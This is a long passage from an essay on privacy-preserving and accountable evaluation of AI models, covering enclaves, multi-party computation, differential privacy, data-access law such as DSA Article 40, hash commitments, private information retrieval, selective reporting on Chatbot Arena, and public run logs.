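Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. If an agent searches the web during a test, its search terms leave the enclave and may reveal the secret question. The procedure of Trask, Messing and colleagues restricts hidden code to operations that cannot reach a network, which rules out this kind of test. Multi-party computation has the same problem, because an ordinary website cannot read secret shares. Internet access is also, according to NIST, a common cause of solution contamination, in which an agent finds the answer online during the evaluation. The evaluator can solve both problems by putting copies of the tools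 inside the enclave. This should work for repairing a program whose files are all there, but not for a task that depends on live websites.

Access to a model's internals is harder still to provide. Tlaie and Farrell describe methods that read or change a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, for example to find the features behind a behaviour or to steer the model towards caution. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte activations per layer produces 1.3 megabytes of them for every token, or about 655 gigabytes for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens. The weights of a typical model of that shape take up about 140 gigabytes. Releasing all the activations would defeat any limit on output, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have reason to keep them private if others can use them to reconstruct the model.

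An evaluator who already knows what to look for can use a probe inside the enclave to turn the activations into a single number. Multi-party computation can also do this with little overhead if the probe is a weighted sum. But finding out what to look for usually takes free exploration. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer to do this on the developer's premises, but they think that is infeasible across borders without international rules.

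In open-ended red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and choose each prompt after reading the last answer, so the developer can't approve the prompts in advance. An enclave can keep such a conversation private, but the output can't be limited because the tester needs the full text of every answer. Multi-party computation is far too slow for a live conversation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token.

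The largest models need many GPUs in several machines, a setup that neither the Gemini evaluations nor the GLM-5.1 study used. Each machine needs its own attestation, because a single fake machine would receive part of the weights, along with data computed from the prompts.

Traffic between the chips also slows the work. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models in Intel enclaves without GPUs. Intel's TDX reduced output per second by about 5 to 11% on one processor and 12 to 24% on two, where the loss was larger partly because the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them. GPU clusters use different connections, so these figures suggest that the slowdown will grow, but not by how much.

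### Whether to trust the hardware

Chrapek and colleagues call enclaves the only pragmatic way to protect language models while they run. They measured a performance loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as the workload grew. For homomorphic encryption, they cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private, but in early 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Evaluations since then have largely removed that doubt.

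Chrapek and colleagues concede that enclaves lack the formal guarantees of cryptography, but claim that only enclaves can deal with attacks that alter a computation. That claim is too strong, because some multi-party protocols detect false results, though few of those built for language models do. Their measurements also provide little evidence about security. They used Intel processors with DDR5 memory, the combination from which the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys the same autumn.

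Critics of enclaves object that a secret inside a commercial chip is a poor basis for security when the adversary may own the machine. Cryptographic systems such as the one Rajore and colleagues tested need no such secret. Petrie and colleagues, who are considering rival states, think it extremely difficult to find an inspector that all major powers would trust. They therefore still favor hardware, but want their sealed enclosure instead of today's enclaves.

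I think the right choice depends mostly on the size of the model and how much harm a failure would do. For a small image classifier in case B, multi-party computation takes minutes, so the hospital has little reason to trust a chip maker. For a large language model in case A, cryptography is too slow, and the realistic alternative to an enclave is an API with a promise not to keep the prompts. Even an enclave that a determined operator could break is clearly better for the evaluator than such a promise. The developer risks more from a break, because it can't take back leaked weights, while the evaluator can replace leaked prompts.

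## Who may ask which questions

Even if the hospital in case B has chosen a technology that works perfectly, it still has to decide whose queries to run on its 1,000 patient records. The same protected system can run queries for both a researcher and an insurer. The researcher wants to know how often a model is wrong about these patients, which matters for their safety. The insurer wants to rank them by how much their treatment will probably cost next year, so that it can charge those with the highest predicted costs more.

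### Four systems that would run either query

With remote execution, the insurer would write a function, try it on the mock table and submit it with a statement of purpose. If the reviewer accepts it, the server runs it on the real records, just as it would run the researcher's. The insurer's ranking function might even be easier to review, since it only adds up a few columns and sorts the totals, while the researcher's function comes with a model that nobody can read.

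In an enclave, the researcher's program and the insurer's have different measurements, but the hospital's key server accepts any measurement on its list. If the insurer's program is on the list, the attestation confirms that the ranking came from that program.

A secure multi-party computation protocol is designed to be as safe as an imaginary trusted third party that computes whatever function the parties agreed on, so the security proof applies equally to computing the ranking and computing the error rate. The insurer could even keep its pricing formula secret from the hospital.

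Differential privacy rules out some queries. A ranking of named patients depends so much on each patient's record that the noise at ε = 1 would make it useless. But the insurer could ask about groups instead. Suppose 500 of the patients are over 60, and the hospital counts any yearly cost above €50,000 as €50,000. One record can then change the group's average by at most €100, so the noise has a standard deviation of about €141. If the true average is €9,000, the insurer gets a figure accurate enough to raise premiums for everyone over 60, and the hospital still meets its mathematical privacy guarantee to each patient. The privacy budget limits how many such questions the insurer can ask, but somebody has to set it, and harmful queries use no more of it than useful ones.

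Reviewers can't always tell a question's purpose from its code. A hospital could use the same patient ranking as an insurer, but to offer extra nursing to those likely to need expensive treatment.

Better privacy protection can make it harder to decide which questions to allow. A hospital that would never send its records to an insurer might agree to run one program on them for the insurer, because the records stay where they are. The hospital could once have refused both requests on grounds of confidentiality, but if the technology keeps the records confidential, the hospital needs another reason to refuse to run the program.

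The structured transparency framework does not specify which flows of information are desirable. To settle this, a hospital or developer has to decide whom to admit, which purposes and queries to allow, how to share a limited privacy budget, and who can appeal a refusal.

### People and purposes: the Five Safes

Statistical agencies have long had to decide which outsiders may use confidential records. Many of them use the Five Safes, a framework that staff of Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The agency asks five questions about each request:

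- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will these researchers follow the rules?
- Safe settings: does the place or system where they work prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise a person in the data?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything about a person?

Remote execution, enclaves and secure multi-party computation make the setting safer, mock data lets researchers prepare without seeing real people's records, and differential privacy makes the outputs safer. None of these helps the agency judge whether the researcher and the project are suitable, so it has to vet both. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers and projects, and a project has to serve the public interest. The researcher in case B could argue convincingly that theirs does. The insurer's application should fail even if the system protects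 the records well.

A good answer to one of the five questions can partly make up for a weaker answer to another. A researcher who logs in and reads real records needs careful vetting, while one who can only submit queries for noisy counts needs less, because she can do less harm. This could make admission much faster in case B. The question about the project is an exception, because a safe setting doesn't make a bad purpose better.

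The framework lists the questions an agency should ask but doesn't set out how good the answers have to be. It also treats each request separately, so it doesn't help an agency choose between good projects competing for the same budget. Rejected applicants have no recourse under it.

### Queries that both sides must approve

Evaluations of AI models in enclaves have instead let each side veto the other's query. In the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, the program ran only after both Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had signed it. Beers and Toner take this as evidence that a company and a government body can negotiate joint control of an evaluation and enforce it. The Gemini evaluations followed the same principle.

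Each owner can veto queries it dislikes. If the model in case B is secret, for example, the hospital can't use it for anything the developer hasn't approved, and the developer can't query the records without the hospital's approval. But an evaluator that wants to ask an awkward question can't make the developer approve it, and the developer doesn't have to give a reason for refusing.

The people a query affects may also have no say in whether it runs. If the hospital and the insurer both approve the ranking, the system has worked as designed, even though nobody asked the patients. A hospital has a duty to protect its patients' interests, but its veto helps them only if the hospital takes that duty seriously.

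Beers and Toner note that in all deployments of OpenMined's system up to that time, model owners could approve or deny every question. They suggest a legal safe harbour, so that companies cannot sue auditors or suspend their accounts for testing products without permission, and legal backing for important projects that a company would rather decline. They cite the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed American law that would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

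### Sharing a limited budget

Suppose five research groups each have a different question about the subgroup of 50 patients in case B, and the hospital's privacy budget is ε = 1. If every group gets an equal share of 0.2, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7 patients, or 14 percentage points, and none of the five answers is much use. If one group gets the whole budget, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 patients, or 2.8 percentage points, but the other four groups get no answers.

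First come, first served is simple, but it favours groups with staff ready to apply. The hospital could give each group its own budget of ε = 1, but this is safe only if the groups never compare their answers. If they do, the total is ε = 5. The hospital could also spend the whole budget on one carefully designed table and give it to everybody.

The US Census Bureau did this on a huge scale with the 2020 census figures that states use to draw voting districts. A committee set the budget and decided which figures should be most accurate. According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, it consisted solely of senior career executives. The bureau had published several trial versions and invited comments on them, and the budget rose each time the committee reconsidered it:

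| Version | ε for data on people | ε for data on housing |
|---|---|---|
| Four trial versions up to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Trial version of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Final decision of June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 |

After the early trials, many people who use the data feared that the noise would make the figures useless for drawing districts. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that the committee chose the April values after more than 600 experimental runs. Such runs can show how accurate the figures would be at each ε, but the committee had to judge how much privacy to give up for more accuracy.

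The Census Bureau also had to choose which figures to make more accurate. According to its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, the final increase in the privacy-loss budget went mainly to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups (small clusters of city blocks) and larger areas. People need these figures to draw districts. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress.

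Critics attacked the budget from both sides. Alabama's Republican officials sued to stop the bureau from adding noise to the redistricting data, though the case was later dropped. The demographer Steven Ruggles thought the final ε was so high that it would protect hardly anyone, and told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy consider such values pointless. By the basic definition, ε = 17.14 lets one person's record make a set of published figures 28 million times as likely in the worst case, so the formal guarantee is weak.

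### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, overruled the statisticians. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies should instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

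The order doesn't change the published 2020 results. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the bureau will release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and fully change over its large annual survey by 2029. The bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Outside researchers who work with the bureau's confidential data may still add noise to their own reports if they state that the views are theirs.

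In *An American privacy emergency*, a statement that other leading researchers signed, Dwork (2026) argues that the motive was political and that the department bypassed legally required procedures. She also argues that combining groups does not reliably protect anyone, and gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Only the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned.

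Suppose the bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms each. South Bend's firms have 28 employees, the two breweries have 30, and the two publicly owned firms have 18. The last two totals add up to 48, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of South Bend's firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 20, so the North Bend brewery has 10 employees. Rounding the totals would make this harder but also make the figures less accurate, which is the department's complaint about noise.

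A department spokesperson said in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but she did not respond when NPR asked for examples. How to balance accuracy against privacy is a political question, and a minister who answers to an elected president arguably has a better claim to settle it than a committee of officials. But the order took effect immediately, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the public had no chance to comment. The committee had at least published trial versions and changed its plans after criticism. The order must also comply with a federal law that forbids publishing data that identifies a person, and the methods the order permits may make that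 law harder to obey.

### Appealing under Article 40

The Christchurch Call researchers would have had nobody to appeal to if Dailymotion had refused to run their code. The European Union's Digital Services Act changes this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the law's two routes to data for researchers. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service and has applied since 2023. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and came fully into effect in October 2025.

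On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and need it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. An insurer that wanted the data to set premiums would not qualify.

Under Article 40(12), the company itself judges the applications. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), the European Commission found that X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

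On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to X's public data until 30 June for a study of the Hungarian elections. The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce, and that they can sue where they are based. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long to sue. So even researchers with a right to data need lawyers and have to act quickly, since election data is much less useful after the vote.

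In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster decisions. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, is cautious because the Commission revealed few details. In a collection of researchers' correspondence with platforms, he found no case of X giving an applicant direct access.

Article 40(4) is closer to the problem in AI evaluation, because the data is secret and the company does not make the first decision. Most of the largest services have their European headquarters in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

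1. The researcher applies to the Irish regulator, or to the regulator at home, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on.
2. The Irish regulator decides whether the researcher and the project meet the law's conditions.
3. If they do, it sends the company a reasoned request for the data. A company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to go to court at this point.
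4. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, and the parties can try mediation.
5. The researcher gets access on agreed terms. The regulator continues to monitor the project and can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

This procedure is almost untested. When Matheson described it in 2026, the Irish regulator had never sent such a request and had reportedly rejected one application.

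It does show how law and technology could work together, with the law removing a company's veto and the technology removing its best reason for refusing. A company that objects because of trade secrets or security must propose another way to provide the data, which could be remote execution or an enclave. The regulator could offer the same options to a company that simply refuses.

Article 40 now also applies to an AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then give vetted researchers access to data and pay for a yearly outside audit. If it breaks the rules, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

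A vetted researcher might then request records of how ChatGPT answered questions about an election. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. They add that many questions will remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. Article 40 also concerns data about a service in use, so it doesn't obviously entitle an evaluator to run 1,000 secret prompts on an unreleased model, as in case A.

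### When the developer decides who may test

Without such a right, evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can shorten a test instead of refusing it. NPR reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its test to fit and then got only four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

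An enclave would not have given SecureBio more time, and agreeing on the code might have used up some of the four days. Companies are also in a hurry to release their models, so a short deadline doesn't prove that a developer is hiding something, but it still leaves the evaluator with less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that this would change only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they had to be. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluations for large developers but does not require them.

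An evaluator that needs permission for its next test has a reason to soften its findings from the last one. METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, though it takes no other payment from them and controls its own methods. In September 2026, Anthropic gave evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its own employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the press releases. Neither arrangement shows that anyone softened a finding, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out.

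Sometimes someone other than the developer or the evaluator decides whether a model can be tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements, but it had not been able to test Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's director wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

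Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with that policy if the US government had reviewed the model first.

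In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Better privacy technology would probably not have prevented this dispute. An enclave could have kept both sides' secrets, but the US government wanted to go first. Even when both parties to an evaluation agree on the code, they may still need a government's permission to run it.

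### Writing the rules into software

The strongest objection is that software can automate much of the decision-making. PySyft's input and output policies already do some of this. Tlaie and Farrell propose tamper-proof logs and role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions that go with their role. A program can deduct each query from the privacy budget and stop answering when none is left. A key server can require several signatures, for example from three out of five institutions.

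The hospital in case B could approve a class of queries in advance, such as error counts with noise at ε = 0.05, and let any accredited researcher run them without further review. No employee could then refuse an awkward query or make an exception for a friend. Software can also enforce an institution's commitments. If a developer has agreed to ten tests and shares control of the key server with others, it can't cancel the second test because it disliked the result of the first.

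But someone has to supply the rule that each of these programs applies. Suppose the hospital allows only counts of groups with at least 50 patients. The insurer then can't rank named patients, but it can still ask how many patients over 60 will probably cost more than €20,000. If the hospital forbade the use of the cost column, the insurer would estimate costs from length of stay and number of prescriptions, which the researcher also needs to check whether the model fails more often on sicker patients. If the hospital required a statement of purpose, the insurer could write "safety research", and a person would have to notice that this is untrue.

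Roles have the same limit, because somebody has to decide who counts as an accredited researcher. A program that enforces a budget needs a total and a rule for dividing it. If nobody chooses a rule, the budget will go to whoever asks first.

The number of signatures required strongly affects how many proposals pass. Suppose five institutions each object independently to 10% of proposals. If all five must sign, only 59% of proposals pass, but if three signatures are enough, 99% pass. Software can count the signatures reliably, but somebody has to choose the threshold and the five institutions.

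Software also can't make people accept a rule. The Census Bureau's programs applied the committee's settings to the 2020 data as intended, but people disputed whether those settings were right and who was entitled to choose them. A short order from the Secretary of Commerce ended the use of noise in new products.

### Four kinds of approver

The table compares four ways of deciding which queries to run.

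| Approver | Example | Advantage | Danger | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution that owns the asset | Dailymotion, for its recommendation data | It knows the data and can decide quickly | It can block questions that might embarrass it | The evaluator can only try to persuade it |
| A joint committee of the parties | Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024 | Neither side can change the terms alone | One veto can stop a test, and the people affected may have no vote | The parties renegotiate or give up |
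| A regulator | Coimisiún na Meán under Article 40(4) | It can compel a company to provide data | It can be slow, and governments can put pressure on it | Depends on the appeals that the law provides |
| A statutory right | Article 40(12) in the Berlin court | A court can overrule the company | Lawsuits take time and money, and the right covers only what the law lists | The researcher can sue |

The best arrangement depends mainly on whose interests the approver protects. A hospital that refuses to rank its patients for an insurer is protecting the patients, which is a good reason to let it keep its veto. A veto should be easier to override when the approver is protecting itself, as a developer does when it refuses a safety test of its own model.

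For tests of AI models, a regulator could decide which evaluators and purposes qualify, as under Article 40(4). The developer could still object that a particular program would expose its weights, but it would then have to propose a safer way to run the same test. An evaluator would also need a right to appeal to a court, because regulators can be wrong and the events of 2026 show how quickly a government can change the rules. This procedure would be slower than a voluntary agreement, but such agreements can continue alongside it, since the procedure matters mostly when one side would rather not take part.

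## Who sees the question, the answer and the record of asking

Whoever approves a query must also decide who may see it, who may see its result, and who may know that it was made. An institution can make each of these decisions separately. For example, Google and AVERI announced their evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but Google could not see the prompts and neither organization published a score.

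| Kind of test | Who sees the query | Who sees the result | Who knows that somebody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through an ordinary API | evaluator and developer | the evaluator, though the developer can read every answer | evaluator and developer |
| Remote execution | the sender of the code and the data holder | both | both, or everyone if the data holder publishes a log |
| Enclave evaluation with hidden prompts | the evaluator sees the prompts, and both sides see at least part of the code | whoever the two sides agreed on | evaluator, developer and the machine's operator |
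| Public benchmark | everyone | whoever runs it | whoever runs it |

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, but there is no public record of how often a developer runs it. A developer can run HumanEval on fifty versions of a model and publish one score, and nobody outside the company will know about the other 49 scores.

### Contesting a hidden question

In case A, the model fails 288 of the 1,000 secret prompts. If the developer could read them, it could look for mistakes in the answer key, contest the score and find out what its model gets wrong. It could also train the next version on them, which would spoil the test.

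An evaluator may also want to hide its method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a developer who knows that the evaluator will measure a classifier's true positive rate, which is the share of dangerous inputs it catches. The developer can raise that rate by making the classifier worse on other measures. A filter that blocks every message catches 100% of the dangerous ones, but it is useless because it also blocks all the harmless ones.

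One compromise is for the developer to approve the code but not the data, as in the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues used. The developer might notice that the scoring program cuts answers off after 100 words, or that it marks "12.0" wrong when the key has "12", but it can't notice that the key contains the wrong chemical formula.

The evaluator could also show the developer a random sample of 50 prompts and then replace those 50. This would usually expose a carelessly written test but would often miss a few bad questions. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts were faulty, the sample would contain at least one faulty prompt more than 99% of the time. If only 10 were faulty, it would miss them all about 60% of the time.

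Releasing all the prompts later lets everyone check them, but a correction may come long after the developer has released the model or customers have rejected it. The evaluator also has to write new prompts. It could spread that work over several years by retiring 250 prompts a year, but developers could still train on the retired prompts, which probably resemble their replacements.

A third party can check disputed items without showing them to the developer. Suppose this arbiter reads a random 50 of the 288 failures and finds five correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. At that rate, about 29 of all the failures would be correct answers, and counting them would raise the score from 71.2% to about 74.1%, give or take a point. The arbiter should sample the passes too, because errors in the key sometimes cause wrong answers to be marked correct.

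Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist an intermediary that sees the whole evaluation, because they would lose some control over it. An arbiter who reads 100 prompts and answers needs much less power. They also note that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and such experts could also settle disputes. The developer still wouldn't see its model's failures, but the arbiter could describe them in general terms, such as "mostly arithmetic with units".

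### Committing to the questions in advance

The developer may also suspect that the evaluator dropped the prompts on which the model did well. The evaluator can rule this out by publishing a hash before the test:

1. It combines each prompt with its expected answer and a long random number, and hashes the combination. This gives 1,000 hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash remains. It publishes that last hash.
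3. The enclave does the same calculation on the prompts it has decrypted and includes the last hash in the signed result. If it matches the published one, the test used the promised prompts.
4. If the two sides later dispute prompt 417, the evaluator shows the arbiter that prompt, its answer, its random number and ten other hashes. From these, the arbiter can recalculate the published hash.

The random numbers keep the other prompts secret. One of the ten hashes belongs to the neighbouring prompt, and without a random number somebody could guess that prompt, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match.

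The commitment also makes the sample of 50 fairer. The developer can pick 50 numbers after the evaluator has published the hash, so the evaluator can't show the developer only the best prompts.

A hash does not show that the questions are good or that their listed answers are correct. An evaluator could also commit to ten test sets and later report only the one that gave the score it wanted. To prevent this, the evaluator has to publish its commitments where everyone can count them.

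### Looking something up without revealing what

Sometimes whoever is asking wants to hide the query from the data holder. An evaluator might want to know whether any of its 1,000 secret prompts are in a developer's training data, but asking directly would reveal them.

Private information retrieval lets a user fetch a record from a database without the operator learning which one. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues point out in *Private Information Retrieval* that with a single database, the user must download the whole database to hide the request completely. *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this. The user can query several servers that do not share the queries they receive, or accept protection that holds only against an operator with limited computing power.

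In a simple version of the first method, two servers hold the same five records, with the values 5, 9, 2, 7 and 4, and the evaluator wants the third.

1. The evaluator picks a random set of records, say the first and the fourth, and asks server 1 for their sum. The answer is 12.
2. It adds the third record to the set and asks server 2 for the sum of the first, third and fourth. The answer is 14. (If the random set had already contained the third record, the evaluator would have removed it.)
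3. The difference between the answers is 2, the value of the third record.

Each server receives a random set, and every set is equally likely whichever record the evaluator wants. If the servers compare their sets, the comparison reveals that the evaluator wants the third record, because it is the only one that differs.

With one server, the evaluator sends an encrypted list that has a one at the position of the record it wants and zeros everywhere else. The server multiplies each record by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the products. The sum is the wanted record, still encrypted. The server has to process every record, because skipping one would show that the evaluator did not want it.

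*Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026) explains that SimplePIR, a leading system, saves time by doing the heaviest calculation before any request arrives. It can do this because that calculation depends only on the database. According to *ZipPIR* (2026), such systems work almost as fast as a computer can read its memory, and possible uses include checking whether a password has leaked.

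To make its training data searchable, the developer could sort hashes of its training passages into numbered slots. The evaluator would then fetch the slots matching the hashes of its prompts, without showing the developer which ones it fetched. This would find only exact copies, and the evaluator would have to trust the developer to include all its data.

Private information retrieval makes it harder to approve queries by their purpose. The hospital in case B needs to check requests, unlike the publicly accessible databases Chor and colleagues wrote about, which anyone may read in full. If the hospital let approved users fetch patient records privately, it would know who asked and how often, but not which patients they asked about. A researcher with permission to study the subgroup of 50 could look up her neighbour, and the hospital's log would record the lookup as an ordinary request.

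If a researcher may look up only 50 of a hospital's patients and her requests are hidden from the hospital, it could give her a separate database with only those 50. Alternatively, she could attach a zero-knowledge proof that her request is for one of them. Both methods enforce a list of permitted records. But a rule such as "safety research only" is about her reasons, which a reviewer can hardly judge without seeing what she looks up.

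### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Hidden results cause a different problem. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under false names and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions. Google tested 10, and no academic laboratory tested any. Counting the separate leaderboard for models that read images, Meta tested 43 versions.

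Publishing only the best of several scores overstates a model's performance even if the versions tested are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

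The operators, now called Arena, replied that the scores of the identical models were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from this error. The margin was about 21 points either way, so if a company entered 27 identical models, the best score would on average be about 21 points too high.

Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a larger effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A model with that gain would win fewer than 52% of its contests against an equally good model. Arena is probably closer to right about the effect of luck, because more votes mean smaller errors.

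The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many versions as Arena's system could handle. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic laboratories that only some providers knew this. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

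Companies that enter more models see more of the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responds that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence about human votes.

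Meta's published entry also differed from the model people could download. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena's rules of April 2026 fix some of this. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes don't depend on the luck that got the model chosen, so they remove the inflation that luck caused. The operators also keep a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

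A company may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and had suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

Trask, Messing and colleagues cite the 27 versions as evidence that benchmark hacking is an urgent problem, but their enclave would not have prevented it. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, each on a new set of 1,000 secret prompts, and every version would average 71.2% in the long run. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 74% by chance. The enclave signs all of them, and the developer publishes only the highest. Its signature is valid, the hash matches the model's weights, and the prompts were uncontaminated.

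Better confidentiality might even have hidden the practice. Singh and colleagues discovered Meta's versions partly by collecting about 5,800 contests from the public website, which an outsider couldn't do if the evaluation ran inside an enclave.

### Logs and registration

To detect selective reporting, outsiders need to know how many tests took place, even if they aren't allowed to see the questions. OpenSAFELY, a British health research platform, shows how this can work, using remote execution on the family doctors' records of more than 99% of England's population. At least two trained people check every table before it leaves the secure environment, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that built the platform.

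OpenSAFELY lets researchers run code on the real records only through a website that publicly logs every run. Its *Event log* gives the researcher's name, institution and project, the time, and whether the run succeeded. In one entry, a run for a University of Bristol study of events after COVID-19 failed on 9 September 2025 after one of its 904 steps. Three days later, the same researcher had completed 836 of the 896 steps in a new run.

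*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the log discourages data dredging, which means testing many hypotheses on the same data and reporting only the ones that succeed. If someone tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks true. If only that result is published, readers need the log to look for the other 19 tests.

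The code can stay private while a study is in progress, but researchers must publish it when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after they first run it on real records. Nab and colleagues report that the code was public for all 59 papers completed on the platform by January 2024, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers in medical research generally. They built the platform, but anyone can check the count.

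Readers of such a log have to trust its operator not to delete entries. An append-only log makes deletions visible because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If the operator removes or changes entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches, and fixing it changes every later entry too. Anyone who saved the latest hash beforehand can see that the log has changed. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so readers need to compare their saved hashes with each other.

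The log also has to include every test. In case A, the evaluator could program its key server to release the key to the prompts only after the request appears in the public log. The developer then couldn't run an unrecorded test, whatever happened to the result.

Secret prompts also let the evaluator count a developer's attempts, because the developer can't take the test without the evaluator. A developer can practise on a public benchmark in-house as often as it likes, and the evaluator will have no record of it. The contract must allow the evaluator to publish the number of attempts.

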